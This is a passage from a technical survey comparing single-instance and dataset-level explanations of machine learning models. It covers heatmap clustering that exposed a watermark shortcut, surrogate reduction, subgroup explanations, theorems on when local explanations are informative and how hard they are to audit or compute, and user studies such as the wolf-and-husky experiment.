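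The coverage objective ignores the sign and size of a feature's coefficient. For f = x₁ · x₂, a linear fit around any instance gives both features a non-zero coefficient. The first instance chosen therefore covers both features, and a second adds no coverage, even if x₁ has the opposite effect there. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, there is about an even chance that x₂ has the same sign in both instances, in which case the user never sees the effect of x₁ reverse. A tiny coefficient also covers a feature as fully as a large one.

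Errors in the individual explanations remain, because the user sees those explanations unchanged. The selection may even favour faulty ones. If noise gives an explanation a non-zero coefficient for a feature that doesn't matter for that instance, the explanation covers more features and is more likely to be chosen.

For photos, the method also needs features that different photos share. Superpixel 12 in one photo doesn't correspond to superpixel 12 in another, so I_j has no meaning without such features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested colour histograms but left the problem to future work.

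### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of a whole dataset by similarity. They studied a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photos with 20 object classes. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that computes statistics of small patches in several areas of the photo and passes them to a linear classifier. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

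They first looked at individual heatmaps, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For one horse photo, the network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. Similar watermarks appeared in about a fifth of the dataset's horse photos, and apparently nobody had noticed them in the years researchers had used the benchmark.

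Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by editing photos. When they removed the watermark from a horse photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark into a photo of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

These edits prove that the watermark can decide a prediction. They don't show what the classifier does with the other four fifths of the horse photos, or whether it uses other shortcuts. Someone who looks at the maps for five random horse photos could also miss the watermark, since there is a one-in-three chance that none of the five has it.

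*Spectral Relevance Analysis*, or SpRAy, automates most of this work:

1. Compute a heatmap with LRP for every photo of a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance within each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it, which gives a network of links, and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes this network.
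4. Use the eigenvalues to find out how many separate groups there are, then look at examples from each group.

The matrix in step 3 is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The entry W_ij is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the number of links each heatmap has. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose we have four heatmaps, with links only between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If we also link 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump from 0.59 to 2 still suggests two loosely connected groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such jumps, using a normalised version of L to compare classes of different sizes.

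The eigenvalues suggested four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider. In another, it used hurdles and other scenery from riding competitions. In the other two, it used the watermark, with portrait photos in one group and landscape photos in the other.

Applying the same procedure to the horse photos without the heatmaps gave only one group. Photos with a watermark look much like other horse photos because the watermark covers so few pixels. Prototypes chosen by comparing pixels would probably have missed the watermark for the same reason. The neural network's heatmaps also formed a single group, which fits the finding that the watermark hardly affected the network.

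The researchers already knew about the watermark, so the class "aeroplane" was a better test of SpRAy. The neural network's heatmaps for this class split into distinct groups, and one small group highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had filled out rectangular photos by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced strips of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use them. The researchers had previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

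They again tested the idea by editing the photos. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photos more than any other filling they tried. In photos without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. The network relied mainly on evidence other than the edges to recognise aeroplanes, but it might still give false alarms when a camera is pointed at an empty sky.

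Heatmaps can also correct a misleading comparison between groups of photos. Both classifiers recognised horses better in photos with hurdles, but the heatmaps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The neural network responded to the horse and the rider's knees, which photos with hurdles tend to show from the front in mid-jump.

SpRAy compares where the relevance lies in each image, not the content at that location. One shortcut probably formed two groups because the watermark falls in a different part of the grid in portrait and landscape photos. A shortcut that appears in random places, such as a logo on a rider's clothing, might not form a group. A flaw in LRP would also carry over to SpRAy, and one that affected many maps in the same way could create its own group. The edited photos are therefore stronger evidence than the groups.

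Predictions can also be grouped by what the network detected instead of where. Dreyer and colleagues do this with prototypical concept-based explanations. They treat the units in a hidden layer as concepts, measure how much each one contributed to a prediction, and cluster the resulting lists of numbers within each class. The training example nearest the centre of a cluster serves as its prototype. With this method, a watermark should produce similar lists whichever corner it is in. However, a person has to work out what each unit responds to, and misreading a unit affects the interpretation of every prototype that uses it.

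### Replacing many simple models with a few

Some single-instance explanations, such as LIME's linear surrogates, are models that can make predictions, so we can test a surrogate fitted around one instance on all the others. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, noticed that many surrogates often fit the same instance about equally well. Their method starts with several hundred surrogates and keeps a handful.

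Let g_i be the surrogate fitted around instance i, and ε the largest error that the user will tolerate. The coverage of a set S of surrogates is the share of instances that at least one of them predicts well enough:

> C(S, ε) = (1/n) · (number of instances j for which min over i in S of ℓ( g_i(x_j), f(x_j) ) ≤ ε).

ExplainReduce can maximise this coverage or minimise the average loss when each instance gets its best surrogate. The recommended version gives equal weight to coverage and to the relative reduction in loss. The search is again greedy. With five surrogates, it is guaranteed to reach at least 67% (1 − (4/5)⁵) of the highest possible coverage, and in practice it came close to the best.

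Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets with several kinds of explanation. In the examples they highlight, five surrogates predicted the model's outputs on new data about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. In a synthetic dataset made of four clusters, each with its own linear rule, the surrogates that the method kept were close to the four rules. The method also matched or beat submodular pick in both loss and coverage on a dataset of census records.

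For f = x₁ · x₂, the surrogates y = x₁ and y = −x₁ together reproduce every output exactly, so the user can now see the reversal that the average hid. But the surrogates don't include the rule for choosing between them, which depends on x₂. ExplainReduce assigns each known instance to whichever surrogate best predicts f's output. It doesn't require instances that share a surrogate to lie close together, which Seppäläinen and colleagues consider its main limitation.

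Coverage can also look better than it should, because the best surrogate for each instance is picked after seeing f's answer. If a classifier is always certain, two constant surrogates, "always yes" and "always no", would cover every instance and explain nothing. Testing on new data is fairer, since a new instance gets the surrogate of its nearest neighbour among the old ones. In this extreme case, however, any accuracy would come entirely from the neighbour matching.

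ExplainReduce has one advantage over averaging, selecting and clustering, in that it compares every surrogate with f on real data. A surrogate that fits only off-distribution copies will usually have a high loss on real instances, which counts against it in the search. If all 500 surrogates share this fault, coverage should be low, and the user can at least take that as a warning. The comparison covers only outputs, so a surrogate can still match f's outputs without reflecting how f computes them.

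### Explaining subgroups

The simplest complete account of f = x₁ · x₂ has two parts: x₁ raises the output when x₂ is +1 and lowers it when x₂ is −1. Several methods look for such divisions automatically. *VINE* (2019) clusters ICE curves with similar shapes. GADGET, the method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, splits the data by feature values so that the effects within each part vary as little as possible. On bike rental data, for instance, it shows the effect of the hour as two curves, one for working days and one for other days.

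Averaging the explanations within each group can go wrong, as Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *CohEx*. Shapley values depend on reference data, and LIME's altered copies of an instance can fall outside the group, so the model's behaviour elsewhere affects the group's average.

Suppose a dataset has a single feature x, with the values −2, −1, 1 and 2. Model A returns x. Model B returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The models are identical on the group {1, 2}. But the Shapley value of a lone feature is the model's output minus its average output over the dataset. That average is 0 for A and 0.75 for B, so the group's average Shapley value is 1.5 for A and 0.75 for B. If we use only the group as reference data, the average output is 1.5 for both models, and both give Shapley values of −0.5 for x = 1 and 0.5 for x = 2.

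CohEx repeats this recalculation as it searches for groups. It starts with random centres, assigns each instance to the nearest one, and computes explanations using only the instances in each group. It then moves, adds or removes centres to make the explanations within each group more alike, and recomputes the explanations. The loop stops when the groups no longer improve, and CohEx runs the search several times from different starting points.

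Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with three alternatives on a model that predicts hourly bike rentals, using Shapley values as the single-instance explanations. REPID divides the data with a decision tree. "One pass" is a version of CohEx that never recomputes the explanations.

| Method | Variation within groups (lower is better) | Influence of behaviour outside the group (lower is better) | Agreement between runs (higher is better) |
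|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| One pass | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

To measure outside influence, they randomly altered the model's outputs outside a group and recorded how much the group's explanation changed. CohEx did much better than the other methods on this test, as it did for a synthetic medical task and handwritten digits. Part of its advantage may come from scale, since Shapley values tend to be smaller when the reference data resemble the instance.

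The last column shows a serious weakness of CohEx. Its runs had an agreement of 44%, where 100% means that two runs found identical groups and 0% is the agreement expected by chance. Two analysts could therefore run CohEx on the same model and present quite different groups. REPID found the same groups every time, although its groups fit less well.

Recomputing explanations within a group also changes what they explain. In the group with x₂ = +1, x₂ never varies, so its Shapley value is zero for every instance. A reader who sees only the attributions, without the group's definition, would conclude that x₂ doesn't matter. If a bank's model rejects nearly everyone in one district, for example, an explanation computed within that district will not show the district's effect.

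Averaging explanations over a group reduces random errors, which is one reason Meng and colleagues use groups, but it doesn't remove errors that the whole group shares. Smaller groups have fewer instances to average over, so dividing the data more finely keeps more of the model's real variation but also more of the noise.

### From the whole dataset back to one instance

The opposite approach is to fit a single global surrogate to the whole dataset and use it to explain individual predictions, for example by tracing an instance's path through a decision tree. Every instance's explanation then comes from the same surrogate.

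Any one of these explanations may be wrong. For f = x₁ · x₂, the best linear surrogate is the constant 0, which gives x₁ no effect on any prediction, although it affects them all. A tree that splits on both features would match f exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation faithful to the whole model would also be faithful around each instance. That is true of a surrogate that matches f everywhere, but real surrogates match it only on average.

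In tests of ExplainReduce on census data, a single linear surrogate had a lower average loss on new data than the full set of local surrogates, but it covered fewer instances, staying within the error tolerance for only about 60% of them. The local surrogates' average loss was higher probably because the nearest neighbour's surrogate was sometimes a bad match for a new instance.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether a global surrogate finds the right features. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each explanation should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. For the global surrogate, they fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier's outputs over the whole dataset and took the surrogate's gradient at each review. This method recovered far fewer of the words, probably because it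 is hard to approximate a function of thousands of words everywhere at once.

A surrogate can match every output in the dataset and still give the wrong reasons for them. If every horse photo had a watermark and no other photo did, a surrogate that detected horses would give the same outputs as a classifier that detected watermarks. Their outputs would differ only on an edited photo, such as the sports car with a pasted watermark.

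## What can be proved about explaining one instance and explaining the whole model?

Two very different models can give one input the same score and the same explanation. Some theorems now establish when this leaves a user unable to conclude anything about other inputs. Others show that computing an explanation of the whole model is sometimes easier than computing an explanation of one prediction.

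### How far one explanation reaches

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from what the user already knows. Suppose a bank gives a loan applicant, x₀, a score f(x₀) and an explanation of it. The applicant has never seen f but knows that it belongs to some class of functions F, such as decision trees. Two smaller classes then matter:

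> F_predict = every g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)
>
> F_explain = every g in F_predict that also has the same explanation at x₀

Suppose we draw some other applicants at random. The explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability, some function in F_predict gives these applicants a pattern of scores that no function in F_explain gives them. Otherwise, the applicant could have reached the same firm conclusions about other people's scores from f(x₀) alone.

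The simpler test of whether an explanation excludes any function at all is too easy to satisfy. A decision tree's output is flat between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero at x₀ excludes the trees that have a split exactly at x₀. But one can shift such a split slightly without changing the score of anyone in the sample, so the gradient is uninformative.

The answer also depends on F. If the applicant knows that f is linear, the score and the gradient together determine f, but the gradient adds no information if the applicant already knows every weight.

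### Why a gradient can be uninformative

The proof for gradients starts with any differentiable function g that gives x₀ the same score as f, however much it differs from f elsewhere, and n other inputs drawn from a distribution with positive density. With probability 1, none of these inputs is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. The proof then constructs a third function that equals f close to x₀, equals g outside the ball, and changes smoothly from one to the other in between. This function has f's gradient at x₀ and g's outputs on all n inputs. Since this works for every such g, knowing the gradient at x₀ doesn't rule out any pattern of outputs on the n inputs.

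Limiting how steep the functions can be does not help. Let f(x) = x² and x₀ = 0.5, where the score is 0.25 and the slope is 1. The constant function g(x) = 0.25 has the same score at x₀, but its slope is 0. Adding 0.001 · sin(1000(x − 0.5)) to g near x₀ makes its slope 1 at x₀ and changes its output by at most 0.001. A user who sees only the score and slope at x₀ cannot tell this nearly flat function from f.

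What helps is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. If the slope at x₀ is s and changes by at most β per unit of distance, then moving a distance t uphill gives

> f(x₀ + t) ≥ f(x₀) + s·t − (β/2)·t².

The output is therefore higher than f(x₀) at every distance below 2s/β. For x² at 0.5, s = 1 and β = 2, so the guarantee holds at distances below 1. If the user knew only that β was at most 200, it would hold only below 0.01. A saliency map shows s for each pixel but not β, so a reader cannot tell how far the map applies.

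Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients become informative if the provider adds a radius around x₀ and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. The provider would have to measure this for the model being explained, but users would not need to assume that the model is simple everywhere.

A larger explanation domain can also help. Suppose f wiggles within ε of a straight line. Its gradient at one point is uninformative because a wiggle can have any slope. A line fitted to the model's scores for noisy copies of x₀, as in C-LIME, averages over the wiggles. If the noise has a standard deviation σ much larger than ε, the fitted slope differs from the straight line's slope by at most about 0.8ε/σ. This works only because the user knows that f is close to a line. Otherwise, f could take any values on a finite sample through spikes too narrow to affect the fit.

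### Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals

The same framework covers Shapley values and two other types of explanation. An *anchor* is a rule that x₀ satisfies, such as "income below 30,000 and debt above 10,000", and for which the model gives most inputs satisfying it the same label as x₀. The anchor's coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get the same label as x₀. A *counterfactual* is an input with a different label from x₀, such as an applicant with the same debt and a higher income whom the model would approve.

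| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate; polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients |
| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
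| Anchor with precision 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

These theorems assume a distribution with positive density over the whole input space.

Unlike gradients, Shapley values at x₀ use outputs far from x₀, but they depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If features are continuous, a random applicant almost never has exactly the same income or debt as x₀. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each sampled applicant, give that leaf any score, and adjust scores elsewhere to keep the average the same, all without changing the Shapley values at x₀.

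A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so a tree of depth 3 has at most eight. For some samples, producing the pattern of scores takes all of these leaves, so none is left to restore the average. In that case, the explanation excludes some patterns.

More surprisingly, Shapley values are uninformative even for additive models, where f is a sum of functions of one feature each, if those functions can be trees of any depth. The values correctly recover each feature's contribution (relative to its average), but the contribution of an income of 30,000 need not resemble that of an income of 30,001.

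Anchors with a precision of 1 and nearest counterfactuals avoid these problems because each guarantees that the model gives the same label throughout a region. An anchor's region is the box its rule describes, and a counterfactual's is the ball around x₀ that stops just short of the nearest input with a different label.

In practice, users rarely get either guarantee. Programs usually find counterfactuals by heuristic search, which may miss a closer one. A perfect anchor is also hard to confirm by sampling. If 1,000 random inputs from the box all get the same label, one can be 95% confident that the precision is above 99.7%, but not that it is 100%.

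Günther and colleagues extend each of the negative results to any finite number of explanations, though for anchors this holds only if the anchors do not overlap. The proof makes a small change around each explained input instead of just one. So if f could be any decision tree, averaging the Shapley values of 10,000 applicants is still uninformative in this sense.

### How much the negative results matter

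An explanation can be uninformative in the theorem's sense and still be useful. For example, an anchor with a precision of 99% is uninformative for deep trees, because for any sample there is a tree that makes an exception for every sampled person in the box and still has a precision of 99%. But this tree is chosen after seeing the sample. The bank's model was fixed beforehand, so a new applicant who falls in the box has a 99% chance of getting the same label. Günther and colleagues leave open a version of their framework that would rule out functions with high probability instead of with certainty.

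This objection also applies only partly to Shapley values. They add up to the difference between the score and the average score, so a user can calculate the average and use it to make statistical predictions about a group of new applicants. The gradient at one point, however, gives no probability for the output anywhere else without an assumption about how smooth f is.

Informativeness is also a weak requirement. A perfect anchor is informative even if its box covers only one applicant in a billion, so Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

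The theorems also concern tabular data and cover every function in a class, but a trained network may be much smoother than the worst of those functions. The researchers point out that people often find gradients easier to interpret in image networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs. This fits the theorem about gradients, but the researchers have not yet studied what their results imply for images.

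The negative results don't imply that local explanations are useless. A developer can form a hypothesis from a saliency map and test it by editing the photo, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the watermark. A rejected loan applicant usually can't run such a test, so the negative results matter more in that case.

### How many explanations an auditor needs

An applicant might instead rely on an auditor who collects many decisions and explanations and looks for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many the auditor would need. They define an explanation of x as a region R around x and a simple classifier g that is supposed to match f within R. This definition covers anchors and gradient methods, and roughly covers LIME, but leaves out Shapley values, which don't come with a clear region or classifier.

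An explanation's local loss is the share of people in R for whom f and g disagree. The auditor picks a tolerance γ and tries to estimate the share of explanations with a local loss above γ. The auditor sees only randomly drawn applicants, with the decision and explanation each one received, and cannot run the model on other inputs.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall within its region. Let λ be the probability that a random applicant falls within the smallest region. With 10,000 applicants and λ = 0.01, even the smallest region should contain about 100 of them. If λ is one in a million, the smallest region will probably contain only the person whose decision it explains.

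Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor cannot always succeed by combining weak evidence from many sparsely filled regions. For every auditing method and nearly every continuous distribution, there is some classifier and some set of explanations for which the method needs roughly 1/λ applicants. They also give a method that always succeeds with a number of applicants proportional to 1/λ, so the bound is close to the best possible.

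In high dimensions, λ can be tiny. In the paper's example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. Any explanation that uses a ball and a linear classifier for a point on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one point in 19,683 with 10 features and less than one in a billion with 20.

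These spheres are an artificial worst case, but photos are probably no easier. The linear model behind a saliency map would work on almost no other natural photo, so its region contains almost no real data. Anchors for tables with few features do better because the algorithm looks for rules with high coverage. An auditor can also catch some lies with little data. If a bank claims that everyone in a box gets refused, one approved applicant in the box disproves the claim.

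Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. If auditors could run it on inputs of their choice, they could fill a small region with artificial applicants. But a model can behave differently on artificial inputs, as Slack and colleagues showed with the classifiers they built to fool LIME and SHAP.

*ExpProof* (2025) offers a cryptographic alternative. The company publicly commits to one set of model weights without revealing them, then attaches to each explanation a proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. This prevents the company from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. The method would not expose the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built, since each is a single fixed model on which LIME gives a misleading explanation even when run correctly.

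### Enough features for one applicant, or for all

A perfect anchor provides certainty, but finding one takes work. Research on how much work mostly concerns sets of features that are enough to settle the model's decision. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) illustrates the idea with a model that decides on loans using age, income and debt relative to income. The model refuses an applicant with low debt but an income below its threshold. Income alone explains this decision, because the model would probably refuse anyone else with that income.

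For a set of features K and an applicant x, the single-instance score is

> s(K, x) = P( f(z) = f(x) ), where z is a random applicant with the same values as x for the features in K.

The dataset-level score is the average of this over all applicants:

> S(K) = E[ s(K, x) ], with x drawn from the same distribution.

Suppose the model approves an applicant only if income is high and debt is low, and ignores age. Let high and low values be equally common and independent of each other. These are the scores for each type of applicant:

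| Applicant | K is empty | Income | Debt | Income and debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low debt: refused | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Low income, high debt: refused | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High income, high debt: refused | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| High income, low debt: approved | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average, S(K) | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Income is enough to explain the first two refusals but not the third. A high average can hide such cases, but it limits how many there can be. If S(K) is 0.95, at most a tenth of applicants can have a score of 0.5 or less.

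The third row shows why explaining a single instance is difficult for an algorithm. With no features fixed, the score is 0.75 because the model rejects three quarters of all applicants. Fixing this applicant's high income lowers the score to 0.5, and fixing debt as well raises it to 1. A search that adds or removes one feature at a time can therefore fail, because a step that lowers the score may be necessary.

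The average score never falls when we add a feature. Koriche and Bounia derive a formula for it when the features are independent. Code approval as +1 and refusal as −1, and let f_K(x) be the average output over applicants who match x on K. Then

> S(K) = ½ · ( 1 + E[ f_K(x)² ] ).

For income, f_K is −1 when income is low and 0 when it is high, so the mean square is 0.5 and S(K) is 0.75, as in the table. Adding a feature divides each group of applicants into smaller ones. Some of the new averages may be closer to zero, but the mean of their squares cannot fall.

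### When the whole model is easier to explain

In the oldest version of the problem, a set of features is strictly sufficient for one input if fixing those features guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. It is strictly sufficient for the whole model if this holds for every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares the two kinds of sufficiency for models with yes-or-no features. Its main definitions don't use a probability distribution, because the condition has to hold for every possible input.

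They prove that the whole model has exactly one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, while a single input may have exponentially many. In the loan example, either income or debt is enough to explain the refusal of someone with low income and high debt, but explaining the whole model takes both. A larger example is a model that outputs the majority value of 21 yes/no features. If all 21 are yes, any 11 of them guarantee the result, so that input has 352,716 minimal sufficient sets. The whole model has only one, which contains all 21 features.

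The whole-model set is unique because a feature belongs to it exactly when changing that feature alone changes the output for some input. An algorithm can therefore check each feature separately. For a single input, whether the algorithm can drop a feature may depend on which others it has already dropped, so it may have to search through combinations.

How hard this is depends on the type of model. In the table below, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other classes, researchers widely believe that no algorithm is fast in every case. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are about equally hard, and Σ₂-complete problems are harder.

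| Task | Decision trees | Neural networks | Linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a given set for one input | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast |
| Check a given set for the whole model | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest set for one input | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | Fast |
| Find the smallest set for the whole model | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and neural networks, finding the smallest set of features is easier for the whole model than for one input. For neural networks, the whole-model problem is still coNP-complete, but an algorithm can solve it with only about one call per feature to a verifier, a program that proves whether a network can ever behave in a certain way. For one input, an algorithm might need exponentially many calls.

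The reverse is true of linear models. Suppose a model says yes if 4a + 6b + 10c + d ≥ 9, where each feature is 0 or 1. For an input with c = 1, feature c alone guarantees a yes. In general, one can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision, then select them in that order until the remaining features can't reverse it.

For the whole model, d matters only if the other terms can add up to exactly 8. Their possible totals are 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16 and 20, so d never matters. If the threshold were 11, d would matter, because the other terms can add up to 10. With 100 weights, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Finding whether any of them adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, a classic hard problem, although standard methods solve it quickly when the weights are small whole numbers.

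Bassan and colleagues study a related task, counting how many possible inputs keep the same output when some features are fixed. They find it equally hard for one input and for the whole model, whichever of the three types of model is used. The count corresponds to a uniform distribution over inputs.

### Accepting some exceptions

Requiring certainty for every input tends to make the set for the whole model too large to be useful, because one unusual input is enough to force a feature into it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies sets whose score, s(K, x) or S(K), need only reach a threshold such as 0.95. The whole model may then have exponentially many minimal sets instead of one, but finding one of them is still easier than finding a minimal set for a single input.

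| Goal | Model | Distribution | Whole model | One input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set from which no feature can be dropped | Decision tree | Independent features | Fast | NP-hard |
| A set from which no feature can be dropped | Neural network or tree ensemble | A fixed dataset | Fast | NP-hard |
| A set close to the smallest size | Neural network or tree ensemble | A fixed dataset, with independent features | Within a constant factor | No bounded factor |

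The first two results hold because adding a feature never lowers S(K), which Bassan and colleagues prove for every distribution. We can start with all the features and keep removing one as long as the score stays above the threshold. When we can't remove any single feature, we can't remove any group either, because removing a group lowers the score at least as much as removing any one of its members. This reasoning fails for a single input, where removing a feature can raise the score. In the loan example, the applicant with high income and high debt has a score of 0.5 with income alone and 0.75 with no features, so an algorithm that removes one feature at a time might stop at a set even though a smaller one would meet the threshold.

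The third result is harder to get because a feature can add more when other features are already included. If features are independent, each one adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. In the loan example, debt adds 0.125 to the empty set but 0.25 once income is in the set. This is the opposite of the diminishing returns behind the 63% guarantee for submodular pick, so the guarantee here also depends on how strongly the features interact.

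Using a fixed dataset as the distribution makes the computation fast, but it can make the answer meaningless. If every applicant in the dataset has a different income, the only applicant who matches x on income is x, so the score for income is a perfect 1 whatever the model does. Grouping incomes into bands helps, but the problem returns once K has enough features to single out most people.

### A search that allows for interactions

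Koriche and Bounia instead assume independent features with a limited number of values each, where every combination of values has a positive probability. Their algorithm needs only to run the model, and it looks for the set of at most k features with the highest S(K). It works in three steps:

1. Write f as a sum of simple terms, each involving certain features, and estimate the largest coefficients by running the model on chosen pairs of inputs.
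2. Discard the features that appear only in small terms.
3. Try every set of up to k of the remaining features and keep the best.

The sum is a Fourier expansion, and E[f_K(x)²] is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that involve only features in K. The largest coefficients are therefore enough to find a good set. With high probability, that set's score is within a chosen ε of the best possible. The running time grows moderately with the total number of features but very fast with k.

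The researchers compared the new algorithm with a greedy search that adds the best remaining feature at each step. In one artificial model, a single feature helped by itself and the others helped only as a complete group. The greedy search took the single feature and stopped, so it missed the best set in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features. The new algorithm found the best set every time.

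On real data, the greedy search scored almost as well as the new algorithm. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, which they reduced to yes-or-no questions. On the five datasets they highlight, the new algorithm found the best set in 138 of 150 runs and the greedy search in 110. But the greedy search's score was never more than 0.018 below the best. The greedy search took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes with five features.

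The guarantee meant little in these tests. The researchers set ε to 0.35, but with two classes even an empty set scores at least 0.5, so requiring a score within 0.35 of the best excludes few sets. They also used about a hundredth of the samples the theory requires. The good results are evidence that the method works in practice, but they don't show that the theorem is strong.

The assumption that features are independent is a bigger concern. For the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Drawing these independently produces some simulated defendants who are both over 31 and under 25, so part of the score depends on the network's output for people who cannot exist. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that independence misses the dependencies in real data, and leave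 more realistic distributions to future work.

A successful search can also return a poor explanation. For a network that classifies tic-tac-toe boards, the best three questions were whether x holds the centre and each of two particular corners. Two random boards with the same answers still got different labels 33% of the time, or 25% with the best five questions. No algorithm can do better with so few questions, because the network depends on combinations of many squares.

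### Most instances can be easier than the worst

The hardness results for explaining one input apply to the worst-case input. An algorithm that has to work only for most inputs can avoid this hardness. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) proves this for yes-or-no features and uniformly distributed inputs.

The algorithm uses a decision tree that approximates the whole model, but it never builds the full tree. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, but any one input passes through at most 20 splits, and the algorithm computes only the splits on the path of the input it is explaining. At each split, it chooses the feature that does most to make the model's output stable under random changes to the input. The features along the path are the explanation, and the algorithm tests them by running the model on random inputs with the same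 values for those features.

For most inputs, this gives a small set of features that nearly determines the output. The size of the set depends on how many features the model needs for an average input, not on the total number of features. A greedy search for anchors has no such guarantee. Blanc and colleagues point out that for some models, two features are enough on average, but the greedy search returns a set that grows in proportion to the total number of features.

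The choice of queries matters as well as their number. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that the random masks in LIME and Kernel SHAP convey only limited information about the model. These methods may therefore fail to find a simple explanation even when a valid one exists.

Blanc and colleagues' explanations are consistent with each other because they all come from the same tree. LIME's may not be, because it fits a separate surrogate for each instance. The user can also look at the tree's first few splits for a partial view of the whole model. But the algorithm can fail on a small share of inputs, and these may well include the case of someone who contests an unusual decision.

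## Which choice helps people with which task?

The theorems about informative explanations assume a reader who draws every valid conclusion and no invalid ones. Real readers miss some valid conclusions and draw some invalid ones, so only experiments with people can show which explanations help them. Which explanation helps also depends on the reader's task. Orgad, Barez and colleagues observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a doctor needs the features behind one diagnosis, while a policymaker relies on a summary of the whole system's fairness. According to *Explanation for Whom?*, a developer and a regulator can disagree about whether the same attribution plot explains anything, because they want to know different things.

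Very few experiments directly compare single-instance and dataset-level explanations. Most compare several methods of one kind, so much of the evidence about which kind to choose is indirect.

### Finding a shortcut

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on shortcuts in 2016. To train a deliberately bad classifier, they chose 20 photos of wolves and huskies in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

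The researchers then showed the classifier's predictions for ten new photos to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then asked again after showing them LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

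| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no control group, so some students may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked twice. The case was also easy, because every wolf in the training photos had snow behind it and snow is easy to recognise in a highlighted patch. Nearly half of the students suspected that the model was using snow before they saw any explanation. The horse watermark, by contrast, appeared in only a fifth of the horse photos.

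*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version with 242 participants and better controls. In each of three sessions, participants studied the classifier's predictions on five photos, then took a short test in which they predicted its output. One group saw saliency maps while studying, another saw no maps, and a third saw maps of eye-catching areas computed without the classifier. Several saliency methods helped people predict the biased classifier's output, so the benefit did not come merely from highlighting part of the photo.

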